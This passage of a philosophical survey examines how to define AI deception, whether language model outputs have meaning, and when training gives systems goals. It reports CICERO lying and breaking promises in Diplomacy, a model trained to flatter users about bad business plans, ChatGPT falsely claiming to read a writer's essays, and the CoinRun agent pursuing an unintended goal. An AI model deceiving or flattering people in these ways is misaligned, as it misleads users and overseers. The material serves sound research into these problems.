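3. the behaviour results, in the way that such states function to cause behaviour, from E's g-desire that A g-believe *p* (or fail to g-believe that *p* is false) and E's g-belief that the behaviour will make A g-believe *p*.

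The thermostat can't deceive anyone, because it has no states about what others believe. Thormann's definition draws on both intention-based and function-based accounts. It requires states that, like an intention, represent the misleading result and produce the act. But a state counts as a g-belief or a g-desire because of its function, which comes from training, selection or design.

### Whether a function can exclude error

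Thormann objects that behavioural definitions can't distinguish deception from error. He criticises two proposals from 2025. Christian Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs away from those they would hold with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Dung counts a system as capable of deception if it can cause false beliefs and does so because those beliefs serve its goals. A system has goals in Dung's sense as long as attributing them to it helps to predict its behaviour. Thormann grants that neither Tarsney nor Dung was offering a full definition of strategic deception.

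In his first example, it is Monday but Mary's phone displays Tuesday. She tells John they must hurry to their Tuesday seminar. He mocks her, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe it is Tuesday. Her action gives John a false belief, and it does so because convincing him serves her goal of not being mocked. The action meets both behavioural definitions of deception, but Mary has made a mistake and has not deceived him.

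His second example is a language model that has learned from internet forums the false claim that there is a seahorse emoji. The model represents this claim as true, and when a user asks for evidence, it links to one of the forums. It has misled the user, but what it said matches its own g-beliefs. The complaint applies even more plainly to the 2023 definition, which explicitly included models that repeat misconceptions learned from text.

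A function-based definition can distinguish deception from error. Mary intended to show John what day it was, which gave her action that function. The action failed because her phone showed the wrong date, so she misled him by mistake. If the model learned about the emoji by predicting forum posts, training favoured the answer because it matched the text, and nobody's false belief played a part. Suppose instead that human raters scored the answers and already believed, wrongly, that the emoji existed. Their error would explain the reward, but they would have rewarded the answer because it agreed with them, not because it misled them.

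Flattery by a model can be deceptive on a function-based definition. Suppose that users with bad business plans gave high scores to praise because it convinced them that their plans were good, and gave low scores to honest criticism. A model trained on these scores would praise bad plans partly because such praise had misled users. If the users had enjoyed the praise without believing it, misleading them would not be its function.

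The definitions therefore differ over three kinds of falsehood, assuming that each one does mislead somebody:

| Why the system produces the falsehood | Behavioural definition of 2023 | Function of misleading | Strategic deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its training text contained a common myth | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
| Misleading people earned rewards, and the response is now automatic | Deceptive | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
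| It represents the claim as false and aims at getting someone to believe it | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |

In the last row, the function of misleading may be derived, since the lie could be new. The function-based definition and Thormann's disagree about the middle row, where error is not the issue. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, also distinguish strategic deception from a reflexive kind. Thormann reports that they compare the reflexive kind to an opossum that plays dead out of fear, and leave it out of their discussion. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) similarly reserves "deception" for an agent that misleads another while privately representing the truth. That would exclude the firefly and probably the women of Venice. These writers are defining something close to what is called deceit in people, and a function theorist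 can accept their definitions as definitions of that.

The answer to Thormann's complaint depends on facts about training that may be hard to recover and, as with the capuchins' alarm calls, on how we sort behaviour into types. A model that answers every question confidently may have been rewarded mostly for true answers and occasionally for false ones that fooled the raters. If we treat all its confident answers as one type, their function is to convince people, but the answers that raters couldn't check might have persisted partly because they misled.

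CICERO raises the same problem. Meta trained it to be largely honest, so the designers' intentions give its messages the function of being truthful, but learning to win may have given some of them the function of misleading. In the game records, Park and colleagues found premeditated deception, as in the plan with Germany, broken promises and outright lies. After its system went down for ten minutes, CICERO explained its absence by saying that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. But the records don't show how CICERO came to send such messages. To tell whether misleading was a function of them, we would need to know whether earlier successes at misleading other players had shaped how CICERO chose them.

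## Meaning and communication without speakers' intentions

CICERO promised England its support and then told Germany that the two of them were ready to attack. We call this a broken promise because we take the program's messages to mean what they would mean from a person. Whether they do depends on where words get their meaning. On intention-based accounts, meaning comes from what speakers are trying to get across, while on function-based accounts it comes from what earlier uses of the same words achieved.

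Grice gave the best-known intention-based account in 1957. In his analysis, a speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker produces it intending:

1. that a hearer respond in a certain way, for instance by coming to believe that it is raining;
2. that the hearer recognise this intention; and
3. that the hearer respond at least partly because of recognising it.

Grice explained the third condition by comparing two ways of informing a man that his wife is too friendly with someone else. A photograph of the pair would convince him whatever he thought about the motives of the person showing it, so that person doesn't mean anything by it in Grice's sense. A drawing proves nothing by itself, so it can convince him only if he sees that the person who drew it is trying to tell him something.

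By Grice's standard, a beaver that slaps the water means nothing, since the other beavers can dive without recognising any intention. He also hoped to explain what words mean by what speakers mean when they use them. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) takes from Emma Borg the point that this explanation might apply only to how conventions begin. Even if people needed such intentions to establish that "rain" means rain, later speakers may not need them to use the word.

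### Words that survive because they work

Millikan's theory of language applies her idea of a proper function to words, grammatical forms, tones of voice and punctuation. As Origgi and Sperber explain in *Evolution, communication and the proper function of language*, each of these has spread because its use has served some stable purpose. Its *stabilising function* is the effect that keeps speakers using it and hearers responding to it in the standard way. A word's stabilising function is to contribute its conventional meaning to what people say with it.

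Speakers and hearers must both gain often enough to carry on. Suppose that believing a true report about the trains saves a traveller 20 minutes, and believing a false one wastes 40. If a proportion *p* of the reports are true, believing them saves an average of 20*p* − 40(1 − *p*) minutes, which is positive only if *p* is above two-thirds. Below that level, travellers would do better to ignore the reports, and speakers would soon have little reason to make them. The example shows how a form of words can keep its function despite a good deal of error and lying.

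Grindrod describes how sentences can then be true or false. Statements have the function of producing true beliefs in hearers, and they have done so when the world was as they described. The honeybee's dance works similarly. A particular sentence keeps its meaning even if it fails to produce a belief, because its meaning depends on the history of its parts. "It is raining" therefore means the same when said by a liar or a student practising pronunciation as when said by someone looking out of the window.

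Millikan also accounts for the speaker's purpose. When someone says "Lovely weather" in a storm, the words' stabilising function is to praise the weather, but the speaker's purpose gives this use of them a derived function, which is to complain about it.

### Hearers who work out what a speaker means

Origgi and Sperber accept most of Millikan's framework but reject her view of understanding. She holds that hearing someone's words typically leads directly to believing what they say or wanting to do what they ask. Origgi and Sperber agree with Grice that hearers infer what the speaker intends and do not merely decode the words. If you ask a friend whether she wants to walk to the station and she answers, "My shoes leak," you learn only that her shoes leak by decoding her words. To learn that she would rather not walk, you have to notice that it is raining and ask why she would mention her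 shoes.

Origgi and Sperber argue that learning words also involves inference. Two children growing up in the same town hear largely different sentences, and people often use words non-literally. The children still arrive at the same meanings by drawing similar conclusions from different evidence. Origgi and Sperber conclude that imitation can't be what keeps word meanings stable.

This criticism applies most directly to Millikan's claim about how hearers respond, but it may also affect which function she should give to words. If hearers always have to infer, a word may have survived because it gives them good evidence of what a speaker means, rather than because its own meaning becomes part of the message. The criticism does not affect her claim that words have functions explained by their past use. Origgi and Sperber extend that claim, saying that a person's mental entry for the word "now"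 has both a cultural function, which comes from the word's history, and a derived biological one, because an evolved capacity for learning language produced the entry.

Millikan can answer that the inference from the friend's remark about her shoes cannot start unless "shoes" and "leak" already have stable meanings. She can also deny that using context always means thinking about intentions, since a passenger who hears "It's leaving" beside a bus with its engine running may simply get on. Her account requires only that people use a word now because earlier uses succeeded, so it does not depend on how each person learned the word.

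These answers explain the words well but the friend's refusal less well. Nothing in the history of "My shoes leak" makes it a way of declining a walk, so Millikan has to explain the refusal by the speaker's purpose, as Grice does. It seems reasonable to use Grice's analysis for what people mean and Millikan's for what their words mean. Ambiguous words are harder to assign to either analysis, because the history of English gives "bat" two meanings and something must determine which one applies on each occasion.

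### An argument that chatbots produce no meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, build an argument on cases of this kind:

1. Words have a literal meaning on an occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and other attitudes, such as beliefs about what the words mean.
2. Large language models lack these attitudes.
3. Therefore, the outputs of large language models have no literal meaning.

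To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners will naturally take her to be talking about the cricket bat, but most of us would judge that she said something false. If so, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though the other reading was more obvious and would have made her statement true. Intentions also seem to settle who "she" refers to in a sentence about two women, and whether "Malik is quite tall" compares him with other five-year-olds or with people in general.

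Not every word is ambiguous in this way, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a more general argument. Sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves, and people could use any set of them to speak infinitely many possible languages. Even when a word has only one meaning in each dialect, there is still the question of which dialect someone is speaking. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a speaker can't mean anything she likes by a word, since conventions limit what she can expect her audience to understand. But she must still connect her words to one set of conventions rather than another.

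This may sound too intellectual for a small child asking for milk. They reply that the attitudes can be *implicit*, and that an implicit intention is a connection between an internal representation and behaviour. Sita has one if her thought about a flying mammal explains why she said "bat". This requirement is much weaker than Grice's, because the speaker needn't intend to affect a hearer or to have the hearer recognise anything.

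Their second premise rests on how the models work. Software first splits text into *tokens*, which are often fragments of words, and numbers each one. The model represents each token by a *vector*, a long list of numbers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the software splits text by how common strings of letters are, so "ee" may get its own token although it means nothing. They also say that "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket. Training adjusts the model to predict tokens. When Sita tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there, but on their account a model has no memories of either place, only information about which tokens tend to follow which.

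The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector a model starts with. As Grindrod explains, modern models recalculate each word's vector using the words around it, so "bat" in a sentence about caves gets a different vector from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. The point about training is stronger, but it is disputed whether training on prediction can produce states about trains and universities, and a model with such states might have implicit intentions by their own definition.

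If the conclusion is true, we need to explain why chatbots seem to make sense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare their output to an ant trail that happens to spell out a sentence in the sand. A passer-by can read the trail by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They call meaning assigned in this way *ersatz* meaning, and say that we give it to chatbot output because this is useful. When a chatbot answers that bats are mammals and can fly, we learn something by taking "bat" to mean the animal, but on their view nothing makes that the correct reading.

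### Words with a lineage

Grindrod thinks many philosophers have applied the wrong kind of theory to language models. They ask what gives a mental state its content, when they should ask what makes something a use of a word in an existing language. On Millikan's theory, a word produced on some occasion has its ordinary meaning if its stabilising function helps to explain why it appears there. The ant's trail fails this test because the history of English had nothing to do with it. Grindrod thinks a language model's words pass because training makes the model sensitive to the conditions under which people have used each word, and this sensitivity leads it to produce the word again.

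Grindrod wants to exclude a much simpler program that always produces the word most likely to follow the previous one, because its analysis is too shallow to capture why people use words as they do. This contrast is less secure, because a word's function also explains why the simple program produces it, though less fully. The program might produce "York" after "New", for example, because people have so often needed to refer to the city. Someone who accepts Grindrod's argument should probably say that even this program produces real words, though it rarely combines them into anything worth reading.

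The theory also helps with ambiguity. The chatbot's "bat" appeared beside "mammal" and "fly" because people have used the animal word near those words, so the output continues the history of that word. Grindrod cites a proposal by Eliot Michaelson that later conversation can settle what an earlier word referred to. Some outputs may still be indeterminate, such as "A bat is stuck in the window" with nothing before or after it, but that wouldn't make the rest meaningless.

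Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer a thought experiment that seems to count against any appeal to the training text to explain what a model's outputs mean. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the texts were otherwise the same, a model trained on English* would end up with the same internal numbers and give the same outputs as one trained on English. They use this against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's suggestion that outputs get their meaning from the training text somewhat as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original. They reply that a photocopier preserves what it copies, whereas a model responds only to statistical patterns that happen to correlate with meaning.

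The example shows that the model's processing doesn't determine what its words mean, as a function theorist would expect. On Millikan's theory, the two models' words would have different meanings because they have different histories, just as Swampman's heart differs in function from an ordinary heart that works the same way. People who reject her verdict on Swampman will find this equally unconvincing.

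### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reach a similar conclusion from evidence about people. They argue that three claims can't all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, meaningful output requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the output is meaningful, while others argue that chatbots do have intentions. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires such intentions.

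Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but accidentally says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She has said something false and will lose the point. If her intention determined what her words meant, she would have said something true about cats, or nothing at all. Or suppose a doctor sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", which he meant for his child. If the nurse then tests a patient, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's written instructions.

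On Stone and Stojnić's account, which word a person has used depends on the process that produced it. Psychologists describe speakers as having a mental store of words, in which thinking of one thing partly activates words for related things. The most active word is selected and shapes what the speaker says, though occasionally it is the wrong one. The selected item belongs to a particular word because of a chain of learning and use that goes back to whoever coined it. "Racket" meaning sports equipment goes back to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and "racket" meaning noise to a Middle English imitation of the sound. The marks left by wind and waves are not words, because wind and waves don't select anything. But a language model can select items that it acquired from earlier uses, and researchers have found that models distinguish the senses of words.

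This also explains Sita's case correctly. She said something false because she selected the word for the animal, regardless of what was in the window. Her implicit intention, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye define it, was a link from her thought to the word, so the two explanations are very close in ordinary cases. They differ when a speaker makes a slip of the tongue, such as thinking about cats but selecting the word "rats".

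Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the quiz contestant and the doctor both intended to say something in English, whereas a chatbot may never have intended to say anything. Bratman's video-game player raised the same difficulty, since he still intended something. So slips show that meaning need not match the speaker's intention on every occasion, but not that words could have meaning when nobody intended anything by them. Stone and Stojnić need a further claim for that, namely that selecting a word with the right history is enough to give it meaning. The slips support this claim but don't prove it.

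Stone and Stojnić also need to explain pronouns, which seem to depend on what the speaker has in mind. They think that in "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", the connection between the clauses determines who "him" is. It is Phil if Liz poked someone because of the tickling, and Stanley if the sentence compares two similar acts. As evidence that this is a rule of language and not a guess about intentions, they cite Andrew Kehler's sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear a mistake about Reagan's sex, although taking "her" to be Thatcher would make perfect sense. This is good evidence for a rule, but the rule determines who Liz poked only once the connection between the clauses is settled, and a defender of intentions will say that the speaker settles it.

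On Stone and Stojnić's account, a chatbot's sentence can have a meaning without the chatbot meaning anything by it. They compare the chatbot to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves even if the program isn't intentionally following the rules. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It produced the statement that it was reading every word, and it attributed to her lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić point out that we can call these statements false only if they mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that the statements are false on the meanings we pretend they have. That answer is consistent, but it is an awkward way to describe an output that Guinzburg understood and could check against her essays.

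### Whether anything inside a model is about the world

A sentence about Paris can have its ordinary meaning even if nothing inside the model that produced it represents Paris. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether and how a model's vectors could be about anything beyond patterns in text, independently of how people interpret them. Drawing on teleosemantics, they require an internal state to carry information about something in the world and to have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

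Text contains information about the world because people write about the world they live in, and most of us, like language models, know about Aristotle only through text. It is harder to establish that a model has the function of representing the world, because its initial training rewards it for matching text. Suppose a text continues "The Earth is" with "flat", and the model gave that word a probability of one-eighth. A standard measure of its error is −log₂(1/8), or 3 bits. Raising the probability to one-half reduces the error to 1 bit. The calculation would be the same if the word were "round". The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* reaches the awkward conclusion that a model whose output includes "Santa exists" may be predicting text well, and so making no mistake by its own standard.

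Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that predicting text can sometimes favour states that track what the text is about. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so tracking the situation can take less capacity than memorising the descriptions. Their example is Othello-GPT, a program that researchers trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Its internal states came to encode whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When experimenters changed the state for one square, the program's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

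*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a match between a model's states and some part of the world gives those states content only if the model exploits the match in a way that explains its success. Othello-GPT seems to meet this condition, and the intervention matters as evidence that it does. But the board position follows from the list of moves, and tracking it would have helped just as much if nobody had ever played on a real board. The states are about more than which symbols tend to occur together, though it is unclear how much they represent beyond the game as the records describe it. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect this kind of result only in limited domains.

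They put more weight on later training, in which people compare a model's answers and an algorithm makes the preferred kind more likely. If those people prefer true answers, states that help the model give true answers will survive because they carry information about the facts. A state can then have the function of tracking the capital of Australia even if the model sometimes names the wrong city.

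*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, accepts that function depends on selection but denies that the selection favours representing the world. It argues that initial training gives a model states that represent which words occur together, and that later training redirects these states towards what people believe. Judges can only go by what they think is true, so later training favours their beliefs over the truth where the two differ. Suppose they compare answers to 100 questions and hold the right belief about 90 of them. A model that always gave the answer they believed would please them 100 times, compared with 90 for one that always gave the true answer.

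Choosing between true answers and believed answers is like choosing between flies and small dark things in the frog's case. Shea's test is to find the correlation that most directly explains success. If success means winning the judges' approval, their beliefs explain it more directly than the facts do, which supports the 2026 paper. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a judge who looks up each answer is an intermediate link to the facts, like the books and instruments through which people learn about quarks. That reply seems right for careful judges, but it doesn't work for mistakes that all the judges share. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, raises a related objection, that models derive their connection to the world from human raters and have none of their own.

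Grindrod is doubtful for a different reason: models already produced impressive text before this later training, so it would be odd if a relatively minor adjustment gave them content. But on Shea's account even a short history can be enough, as when Catcher acquires a task after catching a few objects. How much a stage of training adds to a model's ability doesn't determine whether it gave the model's states a function.

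The objection about beliefs is much weaker when a system is scored on a physical outcome, such as whether a robot lifts a cup, rather than on someone's opinion. In a summary written after the final version of their paper appeared in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer systems that learn from images, language and records of movement together. Some of these systems' internal states survive training because they help the system choose actions that succeed. There is a stronger case for saying that these states are about cups than for saying so of anything a model learned from text or approval alone. Adding a camera or a body is not enough by itself, since a model could still learn only about patterns in the pixels.

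*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes setting aside the history of training. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, its function is to answer them, whatever its training rewarded, and the function of its parts is to do whatever contributes to that. Users need not know about the parts. For example, Roman builders wanted concrete that would survive in seawater, and theirs did because its minerals formed tiny plates, which the builders could not have imagined. On this proposal, the minerals still had the function of forming the plates.

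This avoids the circularity that worried Shea, as long as human intentions get their content in some other way. But it makes the content depend on us, which Coelho Mollo and Millière wanted to avoid. The content also changes with how the model is used. If a state leads a model to give the wrong date for a battle, the state misrepresents the date for a student checking facts, but perhaps not for a novelist who only wanted a plausible date.

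## Artificial agents: goals that come from training

Training may give a state inside a program the function of tracking something, such as whether a square on an Othello board is empty. That alone would not give the program a goal. A heart has a function, and can perform it badly, but nobody thinks it pursues a goal. Butlin argues that some kinds of machine training produce goals, while others produce only functions. He starts from a fault he finds in Dretske's conditions for action.

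### A program that labels and a program that plays

AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. During training it received a photograph, gave each category a probability, and then received the correct label. An algorithm adjusted the network's *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to make the correct label more probable next time. Eventually a particular pattern of activity inside AlexNet occurred with pictures of pandas and led it to output "panda". Training kept this link because the pattern correlated with pandas, much as reward kept the link between a bird's seeing red pellets and its pecking. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions for acting when it labels a panda.

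Butlin thinks this result is wrong, because AlexNet classifies images without pursuing any goal. Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. But AlexNet does learn, so excluding it requires a further condition.

AlexNet's training is an example of *supervised learning*, in which the feedback gives the correct output for the input just received. The output also doesn't affect which input comes next, so the next photograph is the same whether AlexNet labels a panda correctly or as a teapot.

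*Reinforcement learning* differs in both respects. After each output the system receives a number, called the reward, but no information about which output would have been best. The output also affects the next input. Butlin's example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games at a human level, using the pixels on the screen as its input and changes in the score as its reward. A move that brings no reward may put DQN in a position to get a large reward later, so it has to learn to make such moves to play well.

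### How a move gets credit for what it leads to

DQN learns by a method called Q-learning. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is its estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it corrects the estimate:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*R* + γ*Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *R* is the reward the agent has just received, *s′* is the situation it has reached, and *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is its estimate for the best action there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update.

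Suppose a game begins at a fork. Going left pays 2 and ends the game. Going right pays nothing but leads to a room with a button, and pressing the button pays 10 and ends the game. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 0.9, and let every estimate start at 0. The first time the system goes right, its estimate for that move stays at 0, because it doesn't yet expect anything from the button. It then presses the button, and the estimate for pressing rises to 0.5 × 10 = 5. The second time, the estimate for going right rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 5) = 2.25. Further tries give these values:

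| Tries of each move | Pressing the button | Going right | Going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.5 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 9.69 | 7.31 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 9.99 | 8.90 | 2.00 |

The estimate for going right approaches 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the one for going left approaches 2. The system therefore ends up going right, although going left gives a larger immediate reward. It has to experiment while learning, because after one try of each move the estimate is 1 for left and 0 for right, and a system that always chose the move with the higher estimate would never go right again.

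Butlin calls behaviour like going right *instrumental*, because the system produces it for what it contributes to later success. AlexNet couldn't learn to behave like this even if its labels did affect which photograph came next, because its training algorithm only compares each label with the correct one. Butlin therefore proposes that something is an agent if and only if:

1. it responds to different inputs with different outputs, at least some of the time, because of a process that involves learning; and
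2. this process is influenced by information about how outputs lead from one input to another, and functions to promote a specific form of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

On this definition, learning from reward is not enough to make a system an agent. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best doesn't qualify, because pulling one lever doesn't change what the next pull can earn. A robot programmed to take an efficient route through a maze doesn't qualify either, because it hasn't learned the route. But a system can qualify without recording where its moves lead. One method, *Monte Carlo control*, only averages the total reward that has followed each move, and that total depends on where the move led.

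Butlin distinguishes functions from goals. Parts of both AlexNet and DQN have functions, because training kept whatever arrangements of weights had the right effects. Only DQN also has a goal, because its moves are explained by what they contribute to reward over an episode. The goal belongs to the whole system, since the whole system plays the episode. A dog that barks out of habit could have a goal in this sense without representing the garden, if it learned to bark through the right kind of process. Butlin says he isn't describing what it is to have a goal in mind, or how goal-directed control differs from habitual control.

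*The New Associationism* (2026) describes how both kinds of training work today, which makes Butlin's contrast look less sharp but doesn't remove it. Engineers usually train a network to predict values in reinforcement learning the same way they train one to label images, by scoring it example by example and adjusting its weights to reduce the error. In the game with the fork, 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 acts as the "correct label" for going right. But the two labels have different sources. A person supplied the label "panda" whatever AlexNet did, whereas the 4.5 exists because the system went right, found the button and had earlier received a reward for pressing it.

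### Looking ahead, and degrees of agency

A model-based learner can learn sooner which way to go at the fork. R-Max, one of Butlin's examples, keeps a table of where each action leads and another of the reward in each situation. It looks a fixed number of steps ahead and takes the first action in the sequence with the highest total reward. Once its tables include the button, it can calculate that going right is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

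Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, claims that systems that search a model in this way can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Given the system's goal, the fact that going right leads to the button counts in favour of going right, and the system goes right because it represents that fact. In a system that has only learned the number 9 for going right, the same fact helps explain where the number came from, but the number doesn't represent the button.

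Dung, who thinks that acting for reasons may require more than this, avoids drawing a single line between agents and everything else, and compares systems on five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness* is minimal if attributing goals to a system helps to predict what it does, and high if the system represents outcomes and their values separately.
- *Autonomy* is the ability to start behaving without outside prompting, and to rely on what one has learned more than on what was built in.
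- *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help.
- *Planning* requires at least a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, as in Butlin's definition, and increases with how far ahead a system can plan.
- *Intentionality* here means acting for reasons, not aboutness. Having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons, and endorse or revise them, is enough for it.

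These can vary separately. A program that plays video games runs without prompting and can learn to plan, but it affects only a virtual world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, has very little efficacy but scores highly on everything else. ChatGPT, as Dung described it, did nothing until someone sent it a prompt, and language models without tools affected the world only through the people who read their text.

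Dung also says that we can best predict a large text-trained model by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately, whereas Butlin says that such a model has no goals. They mean different things by "goal", since Dung's minimal kind is a pattern in what a system does, while Butlin's depends on how the system came to do it. Dung's scale is more useful for comparing a bacterium, a chess program and a cat, but we can't use it to identify the purpose of a particular behaviour.

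### Text first, rewards later

A language model's initial training resembles AlexNet's in that the next word of the text serves as the correct label and the model's guess doesn't affect the rest of the text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that the resulting weights have functions, because each arrangement of weights helps reduce the model's error, much as a biological trait contributes to survival. Butlin can accept this, since a system may have parts with functions without having a goal.

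People wrote most of that text with goals of their own, but a model trained to imitate it may not acquire those goals. In a simpler case that Butlin considers, we know what DQN does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. This network will also go right at the fork, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because nothing in its own training was sensitive to where going right leads. The button explains only why the examples it learned from were labelled "right". By the same reasoning, a text-trained model could produce the words of someone bargaining for a lower price without having learned them for the sake of the price.

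When people use such a model, its outputs affect its inputs, because it adds each word it produces to its input before producing the next. Butlin considers this insufficient because the model's outputs did not affect its inputs during training.

Developers usually add reinforcement learning afterwards, and it is less obvious what Butlin's test implies for this stage. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats training on people's preferences as a one-step problem: the model receives a prompt, gives a response and gets a score, and the episode ends. Described this way, it resembles the slot machines. But *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes training on mathematics problems token by token. Each token is an action and becomes part of the next input, and the reward comes only after the last token. A line of working near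 the beginning can then become more likely because it led to the right answer 1,000 tokens later.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether something is an agent always depends on an observer's choices, such as where to draw its boundary and which goals to count as meaningful, so they would expect this kind of disagreement. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of doing so. For language models, however, the choice of description doesn't change what the training algorithm does. If it makes an early token more likely because of a reward that depended on later tokens, the training is sensitive to what the early token led to. For Butlin, this sensitivity can be quite crude, as Monte Carlo control shows. Reinforcement learning on single answers therefore seems to satisfy his definition, though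 only just.

The case is clearer when a model learns to complete tasks that take many steps. It may search the web, run a program, read the result and try again. Zhang reports that such episodes last from 10 to more than 100 turns and often bring a reward only at the end. The model's search determines which page it reads next, so training can favour a search because of what that page lets the model do.

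It can still be hard to tell which steps contributed to the reward. Common methods give every token in an episode the same credit, so in a failed episode, one bad search on turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of good moves after it. Useful steps stand out only over many episodes. Suppose a model succeeds 100 times and fails 100 times, and everything it did in an episode gains one point for a success and loses one for a failure. If it checked its work in 80 of the successes and 40 of the failures, checking gains 40 points. A polite opening that occurred in 50 of each gains nothing. If it occurred by chance in 55 successes and 45 failures, it would gain 10 points and become more common without having helped. Shea requires an outcome to be stabilised systematically, so the opening's persistence would not show that it has a function.

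Cojocariu doubts that this approach transfers to language models. Function-based theories of content became credible by explaining animals that natural selection had shaped to feed and flee, and he or she argues that the theories lose their explanatory force for systems selected to produce adequate language. This worry is reasonable for training on text or on people's approval, but weaker when the reward depends on whether a piece of software runs.

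Butlin also holds that systems become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they do, and that not every output of an agent is an action. For example, the same language model might search for a file because of what such searches led to in training, but finish a familiar proverb only because the words usually go together.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Even when a system has a goal, it may not be clear what that goal is, contrary to what we have assumed so far. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the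 level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in other places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, a term adopted from other researchers for cases where a system remains capable in new circumstances but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The reward was for getting the coin, exactly as the designers wanted, so it was not at fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the case to illustrate one way a system can acquire a goal its developers didn't intend.

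*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later reproduced the result, and found that if coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent would later find them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had already found that the agent improved greatly when only 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. Counting coins can mislead, however, because an agent may bump into one by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an ordinary agent got the displaced coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small advantage may have come only from learning to avoid monsters and lava.

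For Butlin, the agent's goal is reward, the kind of feedback that its learning promoted. Only the coin brought reward, so the agent fails at its goal when it runs past the coin. Having this goal doesn't imply that the agent represents reward. Its only input is the picture on the screen, and the training algorithm used the reward to adjust it.

On Shea's theory, the stabilised function depends on which outcome directly stabilised the running. Touching the coin produced the reward, and reaching the end helped only because the coin was there, so the stabilised function is to get the coin. But a task function must also be a robust outcome, and this condition is difficult to apply here. The agent got the coin despite many kinds of obstacles, but it doesn't get it when the coin's position varies. Reaching the end is more robust, but was only indirectly rewarded. If robustness has to include changes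 in the coin's position, neither outcome qualifies as a task function.

The case also resembles the frog's, because coins and the ends of levels went together in training, as flies and small dark things did for the frog. Millikan's account of content would favour the coin, because running right succeeded only when there was a coin to reach. Neander's would favour whatever screen features the agent could detect and respond to, which may have been the open space to the right.

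An intention-based theorist would look for a state in the agent that specifies a result. The agent's behaviour suggests that this result is the end of the level, but a further experiment makes this doubtful. The program has an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward and helps to train the actor. In 950 test images, the critic gave higher values near the end of the level, and the presence of a visible coin made no clear difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got there.

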